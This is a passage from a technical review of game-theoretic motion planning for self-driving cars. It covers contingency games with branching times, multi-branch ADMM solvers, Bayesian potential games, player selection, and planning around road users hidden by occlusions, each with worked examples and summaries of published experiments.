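| Between the two delays | 0.55 s | 0.48 s | 0.62 s | 0.923 |
| Never | 0.56 s | 0.56 s | 0.56 s | 0.938 |

In the middle row, the first delay is a compromise between the two versions of the driver, and the second corrects for whichever version is actually present. The two versions affect each other even though neither responds to the other's trajectory. If the reluctant version became more probable, the ego vehicle would delay more at first, and the willing version would then have less to make up.

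The costs in this example are close because being slightly wrong about the gap adds little to them. In the braking example, where the car must not hit the pedestrian, the branching time determines how hard the car has to brake in advance.

### What the contingency game leaves out

In reality, each observation will shift the car's belief a little, and what the car observes depends partly on what it does. A planner that modelled all of this would have to work out how every action might change every later belief, which is generally intractable. Peters and colleagues make the game solvable with three simplifying assumptions:

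- Only the ego vehicle is uncertain, and it has a finite list of hypotheses. The other player acts rationally on its true intention.
- The planner has an estimate of the branching time.
- The belief stays as it is until the branching time and then jumps to certainty about one hypothesis.

The jump applies only within a plan. Between plans, the car updates its belief by Bayes' rule, as in the previous section, so it is not committed to a branch if it guesses wrong about when it will know the other player's intention. But each plan treats the branching time as fixed, so it leaves out the benefit of moving in a way that would reveal that intention sooner.

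The first assumption also favors the ego vehicle. Each version of the pedestrian responds to the whole ego trajectory in its own branch, but a real pedestrian sees only the trunk at first.

Peters and colleagues write the first-order conditions for the ego vehicle and every version of the other player as one mixed complementarity problem, so they can use an existing solver such as PATH.

### Two older planners as special cases

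Placing the branching time at either end of the plan gives one of the two older approaches. If the plan branches at the first step, no controls have to match, and the game separates into one ordinary game per hypothesis. The car can make only one first move, so it has to pick a branch, usually the most probable one. This approach is called certainty-equivalent planning. In the jaywalking example, when the two directions are equally likely, committing to one puts the car on a collision course half the time.

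If the branching time is the last step, the plan never branches, which gives fixed-uncertainty planning. In the jaywalking example, the car then slows sharply because the pedestrian might block either side of the road.

Peters and colleagues computed plans for 70 starting positions of the pedestrian and every branching time from 1 to 25. On average, plans that branched at step 5 had a lower cost function value than plans that never branched. The reduction was especially large when the pedestrian started in the middle of the road. Whichever direction they went, they would be out of the way by the time the car arrived, so a car that expected to know their direction by then could keep moving towards them.

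An earlier planner by Laine and colleagues also creates a copy of the other driver for each hypothesis but gives the ego vehicle an unbranched plan. The probability of each hypothesis determines who avoids a collision in practice. Only the copies are constrained to keep clear, but the ego vehicle adds each copy's cost to its own, multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the hypothesis's probability. When *p* is 0.9, the multiplier is 9, so the ego vehicle tries hard not to make that copy manoeuvre. When *p* is 0.01, the multiplier is about 0.01, and the ego vehicle leaves the copy to get out of its way.

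When the ego vehicle approached a slow car that might change lanes, this produced a smooth range of behaviour, from slowing to let the car in when a lane change was nearly certain to keeping its speed when one was very unlikely. Keeping its speed is risky if the other car changes lanes after all.

The method also had trouble when two hypotheses called for opposite changes in speed. In one example, the ego vehicle treated it as almost certain that a fast car was approaching from behind in its target lane and that another car was about to move into that lane. It chose a moderate speed, a compromise between speeding up for the first car and slowing down for the second. Laine and colleagues call this problematic in practice and suggest reducing one of the probabilities by hand, which would make that probability a setting for how polite the vehicle is. Their prototype took between 2 and 31 seconds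 to solve these examples, though they had not tried to make it fast.

### Estimating when the car will know

The planner in a contingency game must set the branching time before the car has made the observations that would identify the other road user's intention. Peters and colleagues estimate the branching time by simulating those observations. For each hypothesis, the planner assumes that the other road user will exactly follow the trajectory predicted in the previous plan. It feeds the predicted positions into the belief update one by one and counts how many it takes for the uncertainty to fall below a threshold. The branching time is the largest count over all the hypotheses.

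The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which is 0 when one hypothesis is certain and, on the scale used here, 1 when all are equally likely. Peters and colleagues set the threshold at 0.25 because it performed best in their tests. With two hypotheses, entropy is at or below this threshold only when one has a probability of at least 0.958.

In the earlier lane-change example, the predictions under "stay" and "merge" are 0.4 metres apart, the standard deviation is 0.2 metres, and the odds start out even. If the other car is exactly where "stay" predicts, that observation multiplies the odds of "stay" by *e*², or 7.4. The probability of "stay" rises to 0.88, and the entropy falls to 0.53. A second such observation raises the probability to 0.98 and lowers the entropy to 0.13, so two imagined observations are enough. Two is also the smallest branching time the method allows, a minimum that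 ensures the plan has at least one shared control for the car to carry out.

The estimated number of observations grows quickly as the hypotheses become harder to tell apart. If the standard deviation were 0.4 metres, the car would need seven. If the predictions were only 0.1 metres apart, with the original standard deviation, it would need 26.

The estimate is optimistic because it assumes the other car moves exactly as predicted. If the car's actual positions scattered around the "stay" prediction with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, two observations would make the ego vehicle sure enough of "stay" only about 62% of the time. In about 0.6% of cases, it would wrongly become just as sure of "merge". Frequent replanning helps because the ego vehicle can extend the trunk when evidence arrives slowly, but only if it has kept enough room to do so.

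Mustafa and colleagues tested this estimate in RACP at the simulated T-junction. The car covered 89.9 metres on average, slightly less than the 91.3 metres it covered with the branching time fixed at 2.4 seconds, about halfway through the five-second plan. It covered 91.7 metres when the planner was given the correct time from hindsight. However, the researchers had chosen the fixed value by comparing branching times in the same kind of scenario, and an estimate may be more useful where they can't make that comparison beforehand.

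Branching too early caused more problems. With a branching time of 2 seconds or less, RACP sometimes found no plan within its risk limit and had to use the least risky one available. A plan based on the car learning the true intention very soon can delay braking or steering until the car can no longer do enough of either.

### Testing contingency games in simulation

Peters and colleagues tested their planner in two simulated scenarios. In one, the car drove towards the jaywalking pedestrian. In the other, it tried to overtake another car on a highway, which might change lanes because of slow traffic ahead. Each simulation lasted six seconds, and the planner planned five seconds ahead in 25 steps of 0.2 seconds. The researchers used 70 starting states for each of the other road users and five levels of assumed noise in human motion, which affected how quickly the car could work out the true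 intention. The car always began by treating the possible intentions as equally likely.

The experiments compared the contingency game with four main alternatives. One committed to the most probable hypothesis, one made a single plan for all hypotheses, and one assumed that everyone else would keep a constant velocity. The last was a contingency game that always assumed the true hypothesis would be known after one step.

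The planners that relied on a single prediction, either the most probable hypothesis or constant velocity, failed significantly more often than the others, which all had failure rates below 1% at every noise level. The contingency game also had lower costs than the single cautious plan, but this advantage depended on estimating the branching time. It disappeared when the planner always assumed the uncertainty would be resolved after one step.

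In some runs, the first few observations pointed to the wrong intention. The certainty-equivalent planner planned only for that intention and hit the other road user. The fixed-uncertainty planner braked hard and sped up only once the intention was clear. The contingency planner stayed safe with less braking because its plan accounted for the intention becoming clear soon.

Peters and colleagues also tested the planner with the correct branching time, which they found by running each interaction once and noting when the belief settled. A real car could not do this, because it requires knowing the other road user's true intention. The planner had lower costs with the correct time than with an estimated one, so better estimates could make it more efficient.

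As in the inference experiments, the simulated humans followed the same game model as the planner, so the planner had the right cost functions and hypotheses about their intentions. The experiment therefore shows that a planner benefits from expecting to learn another road user's intention when its model of that road user is correct.

### When the branches are different equilibria

The car may also be uncertain about which equilibrium the other driver expects, even if the driver's objective is known. Suppose that in the go-or-yield merge, the car assigns equal probability to the other driver going or yielding. If it has to decide immediately, its best choice is to yield, with an expected cost of 3. If it can first edge towards the gap and see what the other driver does, it can go when the other yields, at a cost of 0, and yield when the other goes, at a cost of 2. The expected cost is then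 1, so edging forward is worthwhile if it adds less than 2 to the cost.

*Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2025) uses a contingency plan in this way, with each branch representing a different equilibrium. The planner first sets up a table like the one for the go-or-yield game. The ego vehicle's options are sequences of decisions about which gap to aim for and whether to keep its lane, change lanes or move to a line between the two lanes. The planner treats the surrounding cars as one player, which either asserts itself or yields.

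For each combination, the planner simulates five seconds of traffic and enters the resulting costs in a table. It then checks the table for Nash equilibria and for leader–follower equilibria. Because the leader can change on a real road, the planner considers both the ego vehicle and the other cars as leader. The resulting trajectories become the branches of a second, more detailed plan, with weights based on the car's belief. That plan branches after one 0.1-second step, which makes it quick to compute. On a laptop, the table took about 10.5 milliseconds and the detailed plan about 1 millisecond on average.

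Zhang and colleagues tested the branching planner in 100 four-second on-ramp merges from INTERACTION, a dataset of recorded traffic. When the surrounding cars replayed their recorded motion, the planner had no collisions, while planners that tended to assume the other driver would cooperate had some. In one case, a driver slowed for the first second and then sped up. The branching planner abandoned the merge and returned to its lane, but a planner that had counted on the driver yielding could not avoid a crash.

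A planner that used the same table but followed only the Nash equilibrium had no collisions either, so the tests do not show that branching was needed to avoid crashes. Branching did leave a larger safety margin in most cases, but it slightly slowed the car's progress into the new lane.

The recorded cars could not react to the ego vehicle by making room for it or closing the gap. Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with simulated cars that did react, and the collision rates of the other planners fell sharply. The simulated cars followed a standard model of how drivers keep their distance, and the planner uses a modified version of the same model to predict them.

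## What happens when many road users reveal their intentions at different times?

The contingency plans in the previous section mostly covered one uncertain road user. With several, the planner has to account for combinations of intentions. If four nearby cars may each keep their lane or change it, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 joint scenarios. A contingency game has a separate trajectory for every car in each scenario, so these four cars and the ego vehicle require 16 × 5 = 80 trajectories, compared with four for the ego vehicle and one uncertain car.

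According to Peters and colleagues, their method's running time generally grows with the cube of the total strategy size. By that rule, 80 trajectories take 8,000 times as long as four. Huang and colleagues timed the method on a two-car overtaking problem. It took 0.28 seconds with two hypotheses, 1.2 seconds with eight and 22.8 seconds with ten.

A contingency game with a single branching time cannot accurately represent road users who reveal their intentions at different times. Suppose two pedestrians are crossing one behind the other, and each may go left or right. The first will show their direction after 1 second and the second after 3 seconds. If the plan branches at 1 second, it assumes the car will know the second pedestrian's direction 2 seconds before it does. If the plan branches at 3 seconds, it ignores the fact that the car will know the first pedestrian's direction 2 seconds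 earlier. Replanning lets the car use that information once it arrives, but until then the car drives more cautiously than it needs to.

### A plan that branches more than once

Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, let the plan branch each time the car expects to learn another road user's intention. For the two pedestrians, the plan looks like this:

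| Period | What the car expects to know | Scenarios that must share the same controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 s | neither direction | all four |
| 1 to 3 s | the first pedestrian's direction | left–left with left–right; right–left with right–right |
| After 3 s | both directions | none |

Each point where the plan splits is a *node* of a tree. The scenarios that pass through a node share a *prefix*, which is the sequence of controls from the start of the plan until that node's branching time. The prefixes are nested. All four scenarios share the same controls for the first second, and left–left and left–right continue to share theirs until 3 seconds.

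Every node has its own branching time. If the first pedestrian goes left, the second may have to walk around the first and reveal their direction sooner than if the first had gone right. The planner estimates each node's branching time as in the single-branch game, treating the intentions revealed before that node as known. The order in which the road users reveal their intentions is fixed within each plan.

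### Solving the scenarios separately

Extra branches do not reduce the number of scenarios, so Lechardoy and colleagues also changed the solver. They use the *alternating direction method of multipliers* (ADMM), which splits a large problem into smaller ones and gradually makes their answers agree. By the cubic rule, solving 16 games of five trajectories takes 1/256 of the work of solving one game of 80, and a computer can solve the 16 in parallel. However, it has to solve them repeatedly, in three steps:

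1. Solve each scenario's game separately, with every road user in it responding to the others. The ego vehicle's cost includes a penalty for departing from the current shared prefixes.
2. At each node, average the ego vehicle's controls over the scenarios that pass through it. The result is the node's new prefix.
3. For each scenario, raise or lower a multiplier in proportion to its remaining disagreement with the prefix. The multiplier makes the same disagreement more expensive in the next pass.

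The solver stops when the disagreement is small enough or it reaches a limit on the number of passes.

For example, suppose a pedestrian will cross with a probability of 75%. In the first second, the car would ideally brake at 3 m/s² if they cross and not at all if they don't. If the cost is the squared difference from the ideal, weighted by probability, the best shared braking is 2.25 m/s². The plain average of the two ideals is only 1.5. Starting from 1.5, with the multipliers at zero and a penalty weight of 1, ADMM gives:

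| Pass | Braking in the "crosses" scenario | Braking in the "stays" scenario | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.60 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 2.16 | 1.93 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| 8 | 2.24 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The multipliers move the average towards the more probable scenario, because compromising there would worsen the expected outcome more. In their experiments, Lechardoy and colleagues weighted the average itself by probability, which would give 2.25 from the start in this example.

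ADMM may not converge as neatly in a real driving game, because its standard guarantees require convex problems and collision limits make these games nonconvex. The disagreement still shrinks to zero under certain conditions, including a large enough penalty weight and passes that stay in a well-behaved region. Even then, there is no proof that the result is a generalised Nash equilibrium, so Lechardoy and colleagues call it an equilibrium candidate. Zheng and colleagues add that a badly chosen penalty weight can slow ADMM down or give worse solutions.

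### One hundred paired simulations

Lechardoy and colleagues tested the planner on a robot driving towards two people who crossed one behind the other, with the second person's movement delayed by 1.2 to 2 seconds. The researchers ran each of 100 versions of the scene twice, once with a single branching time and once with several, keeping the starting positions, intentions and sensor noise the same. A run succeeded if the robot passed both people within 6 seconds without coming closer than the safety distance.

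| | Single branching time | Several branching times |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 66% | 94% |
| Mean solve time per planning step | 1.72 s | 0.46 s |

Both planners completed 62 of the runs. The multi-branch planner alone completed another 32 and the single-branch planner alone another four, which is too large a difference to be chance. In the runs that both completed, the multi-branch planner's cost was 15% lower and its controls varied 26% less from step to step.

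Neither planner was fast enough for real time. The simulation moved forward in steps of 0.2 seconds, and the multi-branch planner took more than twice that long to compute each step, so the simulation paused to wait for it. The times exclude compilation and the first solve of each run, and they come from a processor with eight fast cores.

Both planners used ADMM with eight passes per planning step, so ADMM alone doesn't explain why the multi-branch planner was faster. Perhaps the separate games are easier to solve when they have to agree on less. Eight passes may also be too few for the single-branch planner, which has to make all four scenarios agree over the whole trunk. Some of its 34 failures may therefore come from stopping the solver early rather than from having only one branching time. Running both planners until they converged would show whether they do.

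The multi-branch planner failed six times, in two ways. In some cases, the robot slowed too much and stopped near the people, because its earlier moves had not prepared it for the second person and it no longer had a way past. In others, ADMM reached its limit before converging, and the robot broke the safety distance. This can happen because averaging the controls from several scenarios may produce one that is not safe in any of them. If one scenario steers left around a person and another steers right, the average goes straight ahead. Failures were more likely when the two people were close together, when the second moved late, and when they went in opposite directions.

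Lechardoy and colleagues write that the single-branch planner also failed in most of these difficult cases, but their totals imply that it completed four of the six runs in which the multi-branch planner failed.

Another test was a highway overtaking manoeuvre with four uncertain cars and all 16 scenarios, allowing 25 passes per step. The multi-branch planner overtook safely, while the single-branch planner did not finish in time. The median solve time was 2.14 seconds, during which a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 21 metres. This single demonstration shows that the method can handle 16 scenarios, but not how reliably.

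### One optimisation for every intention

Huang and colleagues avoid multiplying scenarios by using a *Bayesian game*, in which each road user has several possible *types*, one for each intention or driving style. Each type chooses one trajectory that is best on average over the other road users' possible types. The number of trajectories therefore grows with the sum of the numbers of types instead of their product.

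| Uncertain cars, two intentions each | Trajectories in a contingency game | Trajectories in a Bayesian game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | 80 | 9 |
| 8 | 2,304 | 17 |

In exchange, the ego vehicle gets one unbranched plan, as in other fixed-uncertainty planning.

Huang and colleagues show that this game is a potential game, which a planner can solve with a single optimisation. The soft-gap crossing shows why. Suppose the other driver is equally likely to be willing to speed up (*k* = 1) or reluctant (*k* = 3). The ego vehicle's expected cost counts the short-gap penalty with each type at half weight, while each type counts its own penalty at full weight. Multiplying each type's cost by its probability of one half makes the penalties match without changing what that type prefers to do. The potential is then:

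*d*₁² + ½[*d*_w² + (2 − *d*₁ − *d*_w)²] + ½[3*d*_r² + (2 − *d*₁ − *d*_r)²]

Here *d*_w and *d*_r are the advances of the willing and reluctant types. At the minimum, the ego vehicle delays by 0.77 seconds, the willing type advances by 0.62 and the reluctant type by 0.31.

Besides a collision penalty that is the same for both road users, as in the earlier potential games, this requires two assumptions:

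- Every type has a probability above zero, since multiplying a cost by zero would erase that type's preferences.
- All road users assign the same probabilities to everyone's types.

The second assumption is harder to defend. Huang and colleagues argue that everyone can see how the others have been moving and will draw similar conclusions. But a driver whose view is blocked by a lorry has seen less than the ego vehicle and may predict a third car's behaviour differently. This matters little when only one driver's type is uncertain, as in the crossing, because that driver has nobody else's type to guess.

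Huang and colleagues also solve their game with a form of ADMM, but they divide the work by type instead of by scenario. At a simulated intersection with three cars, they increased the total number of types from 5 to 25. The solution time rose from 0.055 to 0.182 seconds on a two-processor server with a separate process for each type, and from 0.34 to 1.65 seconds with a single process. iLQGames, which did not use the potential, took 254 seconds with 5 types and more than 600 with 9.

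They then simulated 500 merges and 500 intersection crossings, comparing the Bayesian planner with one that planned only for the most probable types. Without updates to the probabilities during the drive, the average closest approach to another car at the intersection was 2.39 metres for the most-probable-type planner and 2.83 for the Bayesian planner. Updating gave the most-probable-type planner a similar gain, to 2.87 metres, and raised the Bayesian planner's average to 2.95. These averages do not show how often either planner had a collision.

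In hardware tests, a small robot merged with one other robot and crossed an intersection with two. Planning took about 0.05 seconds on average, fast enough for the system to run about ten times a second. But the robot's target speed was only 0.15 metres per second, a motion-capture system supplied all the robots' positions, and the other robots also followed trajectories computed from a game. Huang and colleagues say their method does not cover uncertainty from sensor noise or imperfectly rational behaviour.

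The contingency game is also a potential game under similar assumptions. On the two-car overtaking problem, Huang and colleagues solved it in 0.006 seconds with two hypotheses and 0.059 seconds with ten, compared with 22.8 seconds for the original method. Part of the speedup may come from loosening the problem, because their version penalises collisions and mismatched prefixes instead of forbidding them. Their version also keeps a separate trajectory for each car under each hypothesis, so four uncertain cars would again need 80 trajectories.

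### Leaving out scenarios and road users

Faster solvers allow larger trees, but Zheng and colleagues still consider tree size the main obstacle to using these planners in dense traffic. They warn that pruning the tree may discard critical scenarios.

Suppose each of four cars independently has a 10% chance of cutting in. The most probable scenario is that none does, at 66%, followed by the four in which exactly one does, at 7% each. Keeping only these five of the 16 scenarios covers 95% of the probability. But in the 11 discarded scenarios, two or more cars cut in at once, which leaves the ego vehicle the least room. If something on the road ahead makes several drivers change lanes together, these scenarios are also more probable than calculated.

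In a contingency game, even a scenario with a probability of 0.1% can make the car brake early, because its collision limits apply however low its weight. Pruning the scenario removes its effect on the plan.

The planner can also leave some road users out entirely. Removing one of the four uncertain cars halves the number of scenarios and removes one trajectory from each that remains, reducing the total number of trajectories from 80 to 32. By the cubic rule, this cuts the computation to about a sixteenth.

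Planners usually keep either every road user within a set distance or a fixed number of the nearest ones. Qiu, Ouano and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* that both methods need tuning for each setting, and that a fixed number can omit a critical road user or include irrelevant ones. For example, a car 10 metres ahead travelling at the ego vehicle's speed may matter less than one 30 metres away that is closing at 15 metres per second and could arrive in 2 seconds.

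In *Local Non-Cooperative Games with Principled Player Selection for Scalable Motion Planning*, Chahine, Firoozi and colleagues (2023) compared how well five player-selection schemes avoided collisions. They found that ranking players by *control barrier functions* worked well. These functions measure how safe a situation is and limit how quickly that measure may fall, so they can account for closing speed as well as distance.

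Qiu and colleagues train a neural network to choose which road users to include in the game, based on everyone's recent motion. During training, the network gives each road user a number between 0 and 1 that scales their interaction cost in the ego vehicle's game. Training rewards the network for selecting few players, producing numbers near 0 or 1, and keeping the ego vehicle's cost low. While driving, the planner includes only the road users whose number is above a threshold. In simulations and on recorded pedestrian movements, this typically made the game 50% to 75% smaller, and its prediction and safety results matched or often beat those of the other game-theoretic selection methods tested.

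The smaller game does not penalize the ego vehicle for coming close to road users the network leaves out, so nothing in the game keeps the vehicle from hitting them. A safer design would leave distant or apparently unimportant road users out of the game but keep them in the plan as moving obstacles with fixed forecasts. The ego vehicle would then still avoid them, though it could not count on them to make room.

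## How can a car plan for road users it cannot see?

If a van parked just before a pedestrian crossing hides a child, the planner leaves the child out of the game because it hasn't detected them. A planner may also leave out a distant car to save computing time, but in that case it has at least detected the car.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, can brake at 6 m/s², and cannot see a crossing until it is 6 metres away because a parked van blocks the view. Ignoring reaction time, the car needs 8.3 metres to stop. If the planner treats the hidden space as empty, the car keeps its speed and can't stop in time for someone already on the crossing. If the planner treats the space as occupied, the car stops behind the van and may wait there indefinitely, because the van still blocks its view. The car could instead slow to 8.4 metres per second before the crossing comes into view,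 then stop if someone is there and drive on if not.

In their review of contingency planning, Zheng and colleagues describe an occlusion as changing which states count as safe. The car handles as before, but 10 metres per second is too fast at that spot while someone may be hidden ahead.

### Phantoms and reachable sets

A *phantom road user* is a hypothetical one that the planner places in an occluded region. The phantom's position and speed are unknown, so the planner computes a *reachable set*, which contains every position the phantom could occupy by a given time under stated limits on its motion. Suppose a parked lorry near a junction limits the view along the crossing road to 15 metres, and hidden cars travel at up to 15 metres per second. A phantom car could be in the junction after one second. After four seconds, it could be anywhere between the lorry and a point 45 metres past the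 junction.

Earlier observations can rule out some phantoms. If the car saw that the pavement behind the van was empty a second ago, nobody can be standing in the middle of it now unless they could have walked there in a second. In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) keep a phantom only if they can trace at least one path for it back through earlier sensor frames without crossing space the car saw was empty. In eight recorded Waymo traffic scenes, looking back 20 frames instead of one reduced the number of phantoms by 18% on average. Their method tests a finite sample of positions, speeds and past movements, so it can miss a hidden road user who falls between the samples.

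The simplest safe plan stays out of the whole reachable set, but the set grows with every second of the planning period, so the car soon has nowhere to go. Phantoms can therefore cause the same freezing robot problem that pedestrians do.

### Moving to get a better view

Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, point out that the car does not need a single trajectory that avoids everything a phantom might do, because the phantom can only do one of those things and the car can respond once it sees which.

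They model the problem as a zero-sum game of pursuit. The hidden road user is a pursuer who wants a collision and can see everything, and the ego vehicle tries to escape. Until the pursuer comes into view, the ego vehicle has nothing to react to, so it follows a fixed trajectory. Afterwards, both players react to each other continuously. The planner compares two sets at each moment of the fixed trajectory:

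- The *forward hidden set* contains every state the pursuer could have reached by then without being visible on the way.
- The *danger zone* contains every pursuer state from which the ego vehicle could no longer be sure of escaping, even if it saw the pursuer.

Zhang and Fisac prove that the ego vehicle can guarantee its escape if and only if it has a trajectory that avoids the known obstacles and keeps these two sets from ever overlapping.

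At the junction with the lorry, suppose the ego vehicle is 15 metres away, moving at a steady 6 metres per second, and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 3 metres to stop, so it reaches its last stopping point in 2 seconds. From there it takes another 2 seconds to get its full 5-metre length across a 4-metre lane. A planner that avoids the whole reachable set rejects this plan, because a phantom could be in the junction after one second. But suppose that by its last stopping point, the ego vehicle will be able to see 40 metres along the crossing road. If a car is coming within that distance, the ego vehicle can stop. If not, the nearest hidden car is at least 2.7 seconds away, and the ego vehicle will be across the lane in 2 seconds.

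To apply this test, the planner uses a three-dimensional map to predict what the sensors will detect from each point on a candidate trajectory. It chooses the most efficient trajectory on the assumption that nobody will appear. Its objective does not reward a better view, but a planner that looks several seconds ahead accounts for the extra progress that a better view allows later. Before each step, it repeats the safety test with the actual sensor data. If the step fails the test, the car switches to an evasive manoeuvre that ends somewhere it can safely remain, such as stopped in its own lane, but not in the junction or the oncoming lane.

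Computing the exact danger zone takes too long, so the planner considers only a few evasive manoeuvres, such as braking or accelerating as hard as possible. This overestimates the danger zone, so the car makes less progress, but the guarantee still holds.

Zhang and Fisac tested the planner in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In one scenario, the ego vehicle was 10 metres behind a truck on a two-way road. It first dropped back to get a better view of the oncoming lane. Then it pulled out and held its speed beside the truck until it could see far enough ahead to finish overtaking. When an oncoming car appeared before then, it braked and returned behind the truck. A planner that avoided the full reachable set never pulled out.

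At a T-junction with parked trucks, that cautious planner always froze before the junction. Zhang and Fisac's planner accelerated through when the hidden car came into view late enough. When the car appeared sooner, the planner stopped, let it pass and then edged in. It also drove over a blind summit faster than the cautious planner. These results come from five individual demonstrations with perfect sensors, so they show what the method can do but don't provide a collision rate.

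Tan and colleagues provide some independent support for relying on the car to react. They searched eight scenes for the hidden vehicle that would do the most harm after the ego vehicle had made its best response. In six scenes, they found a hidden vehicle that would have hit the ego vehicle if the ego vehicle had kept to its original course, but it could avoid the collision each time. Their limited search found no such vehicle in the other two scenes.

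The theory allows for only one hidden pursuer at a time. When there could be several hidden road users, the planner can treat one strategically and avoid the full reachable sets of the rest. This preserves the guarantee but keeps much of the caution that the method was meant to remove.

### An exploring trajectory and a fallback

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, consider this one-to-one game too limited for dense traffic. They also object to planners that move the car off its path to see more, because expert drivers at an occluded junction usually stay on their path and adjust their speed instead. Their planner computes two trajectories along the lane at the same time. The exploring trajectory favours progress, and the fallback is meant to be more cautious. Both last 4 seconds and share the first half second,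 which the car carries out before replanning.

The planner accounts for hidden road users by lowering the car's speed limit as the risk from them rises. To estimate that risk, it places phantom cars at every position in the hidden part of a lane, each with a constant speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. The risk at a point on the road depends on how many of these phantoms could pass through it within 4 seconds, and on how long the hidden stretch is.

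By the paper's formula, halving the hidden stretch from 6 metres to 3 cuts the risk at a point 2 metres beyond it by about three quarters. The same motorcycle could come out of either stretch, so this is not a worst-case calculation. The published settings are also puzzling. The speed limit reaches its minimum at a risk of 40 for the exploring trajectory and 60 for the fallback. At any risk in between, and at most lower ones, the limit lets the fallback go faster, even though it is meant to be the cautious trajectory.

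In a simulated junction with ten other cars, the planner crossed in 12.5 seconds and never slowed below 1.64 metres per second. A standard model predictive controller stopped completely and took 17.9 seconds. A version of the new planner that ignored occlusions crashed. These results support taking hidden cars into account, but they don't show what the second trajectory adds, because no version combined the speed limit with a single trajectory.

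Each plan took an average of 24 milliseconds to compute, and a 38-centimetre robot planned almost as quickly on its onboard computer. The robot slowed from about 0.5 to 0.28 metres per second before a model junction and then drove through. A motion-capture system tracked the robots, so the test did not cover the difficulties of real sensors.

Zheng and colleagues assume that hidden road users stay in their lanes, so their method does not cover the pedestrian behind the van. For such cases, they suggest learning the risk from data. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) takes this approach, using recorded traffic with simulated hidden road users added as training data.

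### Watching drivers who can see more

A driver in the next lane may have a clear view of the road that the lorry hides from the ego vehicle. If that driver slows before the junction, a car may be coming. Qiu and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Inferring Occluded Agent Behavior in Dynamic Games from Noise Corrupted Observations*, treat this inference as an inverse game with one hidden player. Like Peters's joint method, their estimator fits all players' costs and trajectories together. It has no measurements of the hidden player's trajectory, but that trajectory must belong to the same equilibrium as the others.

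In the soft-gap crossing, the ego vehicle can infer a hidden car's motion and its driver's reluctance to speed up from the delay of a visible car. Suppose the ego vehicle sees the visible car delay its arrival by 0.857 seconds but cannot see the car on the other road. The visible driver's best response is *d*₁ = (2 − *d*₂)/2, so the hidden car must be arriving *d*₂ = 2 − 2*d*₁ = 0.286 seconds early. The hidden driver's best response then gives *k* = 3 for that driver's reluctance to speed up.

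This calculation assumes that the cars would otherwise have arrived together and that the game models exactly how much the visible driver minds a short gap. It is also sensitive to noise, since an error of 0.05 seconds in the measured delay changes *k* to 2.1 or 4.9.

It also produces a hidden driver whatever the visible one does, because the number of players is fixed in advance. If the visible driver slows down to read a street sign, the equations still give a hidden driver with *k* = 3. If the visible driver doesn't slow at all, they give one with *k* = 0, who makes all the room.

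Qiu and Fridovich-Keil therefore use a contingency game to handle the separate question of whether anyone is there. The game considers two hypotheses, one in which the hidden road users exist and move as estimated and one in which there are none. The plan branches at the time when the ego vehicle is expected to be able to see which is true. The researchers set this time and the probability of each hypothesis beforehand, so another driver's braking changes the estimated position of a hidden car but not the probability that one exists.

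They tested the two parts separately before combining them. To test the estimator, they simulated three road users, one of them hidden from the observer, with 20 sets of noisy measurements at each of 11 noise levels. The estimator recovered the hidden road user's trajectory. It also estimated the visible road users' trajectories and costs more accurately than a version that assumed only two players, presumably because their reactions to the hidden road user distorted the two-player estimates.

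The researchers tested the planner without measurement noise on 100 random sets of starting positions and goals, in scenes with four, six and eight road users who could not all see each other at first. Road users kept further apart with the contingency game than with a planner that ignored anyone hidden. A later branching time increased the distance. Changing the probability that hidden road users existed made no significant difference.

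The combined test used a junction where a visible car braked for vehicles that the ego vehicle couldn't see. The paper gives three values for each measure without labelling them, and they look like quartiles. These are the middle values:

| | Estimates hidden vehicles | Ignores hidden vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Average position error, visible vehicle | 0.58 m | 0.69 m |
| Average position error, hidden vehicles | 0.80 m | no estimate |
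| Closest approach to visible vehicle | 1.36 m | 1.27 m |
| Closest approach to initially hidden vehicles | 4.67 m | 3.70 m |

Almost a metre of extra room is a useful gain, but the highest of the three values differs by only 0.1 metres (4.68 against 4.58). The test also favoured the method, because the visible driver was braking for hidden vehicles, could see them all, and played the kind of game the estimator assumed. Qiu and Fridovich-Keil do not report a test in which a driver brakes for another reason, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

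### Hoping for an empty road while keeping room to stop

Nyberg and colleagues, prompted partly by collisions in which a large vehicle hid another road user from a driverless car, separate what the car expects from what it must survive. Their planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles and keeps a segment only if it meets two conditions:

- The "hope" condition requires the segment to avoid the visible road users on their predicted paths, assuming that nobody emerges from an occlusion.
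- The "prepare" condition requires a fallback from the end of the segment that avoids every state any road user could reach, including hidden ones.

The planner then picks the remaining profile that performs best in the optimistic scenario. Unlike a contingency game, this method doesn't require a probability that someone is hidden, because hidden road users affect the plan only by ruling out segments that leave no safe fallback.

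The guarantee carries over from one step to the next. The car starts with a safe fallback and, at each replanning step, looks for a new plan whose first part leaves it with another safe fallback. If it finds none, it carries out the fallback from the previous step, which is still safe because the earlier calculation allowed for everything that could have happened since. This requires the reachable sets to cover everything hidden road users might do. Nyberg and colleagues limit these sets by traffic rules, so the guarantee does not cover someone who breaks the rules in a way the sets leave out. They also assume that the sensors detect everything in view.

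One test of the planner uses a single lane that goes over a crest. The ego vehicle's target speed is 15 metres per second, and its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. Stopping from the target speed therefore takes 25.5 metres. Near the crest, the vehicle can see only 15 metres ahead, which is enough to stop from about 11.3 metres per second. The assumed top speed for hidden cars is 20 metres per second, but the hidden car that limits the ego vehicle's speed is a stationary one just out of sight.

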